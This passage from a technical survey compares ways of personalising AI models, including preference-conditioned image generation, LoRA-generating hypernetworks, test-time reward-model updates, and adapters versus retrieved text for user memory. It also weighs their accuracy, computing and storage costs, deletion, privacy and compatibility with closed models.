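PAMELA's raters preferred pictures optimised for them to pictures optimised for someone else only about 54% of the time. Unlike ratings, the comments ViPer uses explain why someone likes a picture, and ViPer makes large changes to colour and style. Salehi and colleagues also tried to limit how much tastes overlapped between participants, which would make participants prefer their own pictures to each other's more often than random users would.

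*Draw Your Mind* (Kim, Ahn and Seo, 2025) introduces DrUM, a method that needs no comments or ratings. It selects about a tenth of a user's past prompts that together represent the whole history well. A small network then blends the encodings of these prompts with that of the current prompt and passes the result to the generator. The researchers trained this network on three million ordinary captions, without any users' data, and it works with several generators that share the same text encoders.

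On real users' prompt histories, DrUM made Stable Diffusion 3's pictures more similar to both the current prompt (from 22.6 to 25.1 on a standard similarity score) and the past ones (from 12.8 to 15.9). With histories of films watched, similarity to the current prompt fell from 37.7 to 30.2. Kim and colleagues collected no human ratings, and past prompts don't show whether users liked the results.

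PAT, from Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, does learn from preference pairs. It works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model labels 50,000 pictures for 512 visual attributes, and a neural network compresses these into 50 dimensions.
2. A second network learns to score any picture on the 50 dimensions.
3. For each user, PAT fits 50 weights to their preference pairs. It treats them as the average user's weights plus a personal deviation, so users with few pairs stay close to the average.
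4. To make a picture, PAT calculates how to change the generator's starting noise so that the user's score rises. It repeats this 30 times while the generator's weights stay fixed.

PAT correctly predicted about 77% of the choices made by 631 real users of Pick-a-Pic. Using the same weights for everybody was 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points less accurate, depending on how many pairs the users had supplied. Most had supplied more than 60 pairs, and PAT was not tested on anyone with fewer than 11.

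PAT's pictures beat those of the unpersonalised generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, in 63.0% of comparisons. PPD, which fine-tunes the generator, won 58.5%, and adding a written profile to the prompt won 55.7%. However, the judge was GPT-5.5, which inferred each person's taste from ten of their real choices. Bai and colleagues didn't test pictures optimised for the average user or for somebody else, so it isn't certain how much of the gain came from personalisation. General quality scores didn't improve, which suggests that PAT wasn't just making better pictures. Each picture takes at least 30 times as much computation as an ordinary one, because the generator must run again after every change to the noise.

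### Producing an adapter in one pass

A hypernetwork is a network whose output is the weights of another network. It can produce a personal adapter from a user's examples without any training for that user. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, designed one for phones, where ordinary fine-tuning needs too much memory:

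1. The phone's language model reads examples of the user's writing. A small adapter, the same for everyone, makes it condense them into a single vector.
2. A set of small networks converts this vector into the matrices of a LoRA adapter. The vector first passes through a narrow layer, so each user's adapter is in effect a mixture of common building blocks.
3. The phone attaches the new adapter to the same language model and can delete the networks that produced it.

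Google trains the hypernetwork beforehand on many users' data. During training, the hypernetwork generates an adapter from some of a user's examples and is updated to reduce the adapter's error on that user's other examples. The method worked better when the hypernetwork also learned to reproduce the predictions of a model that had the user's examples in its prompt.

Augenstein and colleagues tested two small Gemma models, with 1 and 2 billion weights, on writing product reviews, Reddit posts and titles of scholarly papers. In every test, the hypernetwork's adapters produced text with the highest or nearly the highest word overlap with the users' own texts. For reviews and posts, they scored better than a shared adapter for more than three quarters of users in almost all configurations. Titles were hard to personalise by any method.

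Another hypernetwork, P2P, starts from a written profile. Cao and colleagues compared it with their own method, TAP-PER, and with prompting on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task and measure | No personal data | Best of five prompting set-ups | OPPU adapter | P2P | TAP-PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a cited paper, accuracy | 64.2% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| Sorting news, accuracy | 78.9% | 80.3% | 79.4% | 80.3% | 83.8% |
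| Tagging films, accuracy | 59.5% | 59.8% | 67.9% | 64.5% | 75.1% |
| Predicting ratings, average error in stars | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.209 | 0.219 |
| Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.512 | 0.516 | 0.502 | 0.495 | 0.538 |

P2P beat a separately trained adapter on four of the six tasks without any training for the user. Prompting helped with citations and news but hardly at all with the other tasks, even though the table reports the best of five prompting set-ups for each task. The best set-up differed between tasks, so a developer would have to find it by testing.

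A hypernetwork may work poorly for people with very unusual habits, as may LINEUP and other methods with shared building blocks. Augenstein and colleagues think only fine-tuning would help these people much.

### Training at the moment of use

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights for the user just before the model answers. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a reward model, because reward models that only read the user's past preference pairs in the prompt made little use of which answer the user had preferred. The pairs did affect the predictions, but when the researchers swapped the labels, so that every preferred answer became the rejected one, the models changed only 14% of the predictions they had got right.

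Their method, P-TTT, puts the labels into the weights directly. For each past pair $i$, let $k_i^{+}$ and $k_i^{-}$ be the internal state of one layer at the end of the preferred and the rejected answer, and let $v$ be a direction that raises the final score. The layer's weights become

$$W_u=W_0+\eta\sum_i v\,\big(k_i^{+}-k_i^{-}\big)^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the change. When the model scores a new answer with internal state $k$, the added part contributes an amount proportional to $\sum_i(k_i^{+}\cdot k-k_i^{-}\cdot k)$. The score therefore rises if the new answer resembles the answers the user preferred more than the ones they rejected. If its similarity is 0.8 to a preferred answer and 0.3 to the rejected one, that pair contributes $+0.5$, and swapping the labels would change this to $-0.5$. The formula needs no repeated optimisation, so the update takes a single pass through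 the examples.

After the labels were swapped, P-TTT changed 78% of the predictions it had previously got right. It was also more accurate on three sets of simulated users. With a 1-billion-weight Llama model, accuracy was:

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 49.9% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| Past pairs in the prompt | 51.9% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
| PLUS | 51.4% | 58.7% | 50.8% |
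| Meta Reward Modeling | 70.7% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
| P-TTT | 74.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% |

P-TTT scored answers 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as a model with the pairs in its prompt, and six to ten times as fast as fine-tuning for each user. But P-TTT only scores answers, so a system still needs a language model to write them.

### Style in weights, facts in text

Personal information includes facts as well as preferences, and storing facts in an adapter is risky. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared training a Qwen3 4B adapter on users' histories with retrieving passages from the same histories. For 50 real short-story writers, the adapters raised the probability of each token of the writer's next text by about 60% on average, compared with about 6% for retrieval.

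Deng then asked questions about 50 invented users. When the history didn't contain the answer, the model with retrieval correctly replied 99.0% of the time that the subject had never come up. The adapters did so only 8.7% of the time and otherwise made up an answer. The retrieval prompt included an instruction to say when nothing relevant was found, and giving the adapters a similar instruction raised their figure to 53.3%. The adapters were better at recalling facts that the history did contain. In the main results, they answered 74% of these questions correctly, compared with 35% for retrieval.

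The style result is less robust, since on Llama 3.1 8B the adapters' advantage in style disappeared, while their disadvantage on absent facts grew. A system could still combine the two by keeping the user's style in an adapter and facts about the user's life in text. Deng found that a small classifier could usually predict from the question alone which kind of memory to use.

### Why the results conflict

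Most of the tests in which prompting failed used small models. P-TTT's comparisons used models with 0.5 and 1 billion weights, the phone experiments used 1 and 2 billion, and FaST's prompting baselines used 3 billion. A small model may be unable to work out a person's taste from a list of labelled pairs. With past pairs in the prompt, the smallest model in Wang and colleagues' tests ordered 97% of the training pairs correctly but only 53% of new ones, so it had probably learned to recognise the examples instead of the preferences. This may also explain why PLUS did well in its original tests but hardly better than a pooled model here.

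The content of the prompt matters as much as the size of the model. In FSPO's tests, an untrained model did far better with the user's true profile in its prompt than with some of the user's labelled pairs. Fradkin and colleagues also described the simulated users' true tastes to Gemini in plain words. Prompting works well when someone has already worked out what the user wants, but badly when the model has to infer it from raw choices.

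The choice of measure can even reverse the ranking. In Augenstein and colleagues' experiments, the model with examples in its prompt was the best at predicting users' texts token by token, but the texts it generated had the lowest word overlap with the real ones. Both measures assess how closely a model imitates the user's writing, not which text the user would rather read.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* found that strong models can personalise badly too. None of these studies had real users compare a strong 2026 model with their profile in its prompt to the same model after training on their data. Without that comparison, the poor results from prompting small models are weak evidence about current assistants. The good results from prompting larger models come mostly from tests with simulated users.

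### What each approach costs

An original OPPU adapter takes up 8.4 megabytes, or 8.4 terabytes for a million users. A written profile of 581 tokens takes up about 2.3 kilobytes, or 2.3 gigabytes for a million users. But the model has to process the profile again for every request, whereas an adapter adds nothing to the prompt.

Reading the profile adds little time for one user. Cao and colleagues measured 108 milliseconds for Llama 3.1 8B to read a 1,024-token prompt and begin its answer, and 29 milliseconds for each token it then wrote. At those speeds, the profile adds about 61 milliseconds to the 5.8 seconds needed for a 200-token answer. For a million users who each make ten requests a day, it adds 5.8 billion tokens of reading a day, which would take one data-centre chip about 170 hours.

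At the 7 seconds to 7 minutes per user measured in the original experiments, training a million OPPU adapters would take between 2,000 and 120,000 hours. A system that reads users' profiles at inference time instead would spend that many hours reading them in 12 days to two years. The comparison is rough because the two measurements used different models and may have used different chips. It still shows that training saves time only if people use the system heavily and their adapters stay useful for long enough.

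To avoid having the model reread the profile, a company can store the model's internal state after the first reading. For Llama 3.1 8B, this state takes 131 kilobytes per token, or 76 megabytes for the whole profile, nine times as much as the adapter. Storing that much is practical during a conversation but expensive to do permanently for every user.

Disk space for adapters is fairly cheap by comparison. Serving many users with different adapters at once is harder, though learned vectors such as TAP-PER's make this easier. A hypernetwork removes the need to train for each user, but its adapters take as much storage as any others of the same size.

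Choosing among ten candidates means generating ten answers. Generating them in parallel limits the delay but not the computation. With the figures above, nine additional 200-token answers mean generating 1,800 more tokens, which takes far more computation than reading a 581-token profile.

### How much the user has to provide

A user can write a profile without labelling anything. ViPer needs comments on at least eight pictures, and in Fradkin and colleagues' tests, simulated learning from 40 choices recovered over half of the value of knowing someone's tastes. Small trained parts need similar numbers, as FaST showed with a few dozen answers, so inference-time methods don't generally need fewer labels. But they can also use statements and comments, such as "I dislike emoji", which might take many comparisons to establish otherwise.

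Stated preferences also have limits, as the PRISM ratings showed, but a system can start from what the user says and then correct that using their choices.

### Updating, deletion and privacy

A change to a written profile applies from the next request, and retrieval can use a new record as soon as the system stores it. A trained adapter has to be trained again to incorporate new data. A hypernetwork only has to process the new examples to produce a new adapter, and P-TTT only has to add another pair to its sum.

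Deleting a user's profile, history or private adapter removes the copy that personalises their answers. Removing one fact is harder, because although the user can delete a sentence from a profile, an adapter mixes everything it learned. The reliable way to remove one item from an adapter is to train a new one on the remaining data, which requires keeping the history, and someone worried about privacy may not want that. None of these deletions removes what the user's data contributed to a shared part, such as a hypernetwork or PLUS's summariser.

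Text exposes private information more openly than an adapter does. Every request sends the profile or the retrieved records to whoever runs the model, and the model may repeat private details in an answer that the user then shares. An adapter keeps the text out of the prompt, but it can still reveal what the text said. In Deng's tests, adapters answered 74% of questions about facts in the user's history, compared with 3% for a model that had never seen it. Anyone who obtained such an adapter could therefore recover much of the history by asking questions. Cao and colleagues also warn that learned vectors offer no formal guarantee of privacy, and recommend encrypting them, controlling access to them and limiting how long a company keeps them.

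Running the whole system on a phone keeps the user's own data there. The hypernetwork still has to learn from other people's data, and Augenstein and colleagues propose training it on protected server hardware. They leave differential privacy for later work. This technique adds noise during training to hide each person's contribution.

A user can read and correct a profile but not an adapter. Weights on named qualities, as in FaST, are somewhere in between. But the model may not follow a profile even when the user can read it, just as the test with swapped labels shows that it may not follow examples in the prompt.

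### New models and closed models

A written profile works with any language model that can read it, so PLUS's summaries could help GPT-4o. A personal reward model can also be kept when the generator changes, because it scores outputs. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so a developer who changes the base model must retrain all the adapters or lose their benefits. Midjourney's profiles did carry over to a new version, but the company controls both models.

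Outside developers can't use some methods when a model's weights are closed. Profiles, retrieval and choosing among finished answers need only ordinary access to the model. PAT must calculate how changing the starting noise affects the picture, which requires running the generator's internal calculations. A LoRA adapter requires either the weights or a fine-tuning service.

The major assistants personalise mainly through text. OpenAI added custom instructions to ChatGPT in 2023 and saved memories in 2024, and from April 2025 ChatGPT could also draw on past conversations. Claude and Gemini gained similar memory features later in 2025. OpenAI also added DPO to its fine-tuning service in December 2024, for some of its models. Developers could use that service to train a model on their own datasets, but they could not download the resulting weights. The service did not train a separate ChatGPT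 for each subscriber.

Phones offer more support for adapters. According to Augenstein and colleagues, Android's system for on-device models supports LoRA. Apple released tools in 2025 that let developers train adapters for its on-device model, but each adapter works with only one version of that model.

### Which approach suits which conditions

The approaches can work together. A system might start with a written profile, use retrieval for facts, and train an adapter only for heavy users whose style the prompt doesn't capture.

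| Approach | Conditions that favour it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Written profile in the prompt | A strong or closed model, few labels, and a user who can state preferences or wants to edit them | The model reads it at every request and may not follow it |
| Retrieved records | Personal facts, frequent changes, and a need to delete single items | Results depend on finding the right records, and private text enters the prompt |
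| Choosing among candidates | A good personal reward model, varied answers, and a generator that often changes | Every candidate costs a full generation |
| Guiding tokens or image noise | Access to the model's internals, and candidates that rarely contain what the user wants | Heavy computation, and reward models that may misjudge unfinished text |
| Conditioning an image generator on likes or past prompts | Tastes in style that users can point to in pictures, and an open generator | Past prompts don't show what the user liked |
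| Adapter from a hypernetwork | A small model on a phone, a stable style, and training data from similar people | Poor results for people unlike the training users |
| Brief training at the moment of use | A small reward model, and preference pairs that keep arriving | Tests so far cover only simulated users, and the method only scores answers |
| Trained personal adapter or vector | A long history, heavy use, open weights, and a style that prompts fail to capture | Retraining for new data and new base models, and little that the user can inspect |
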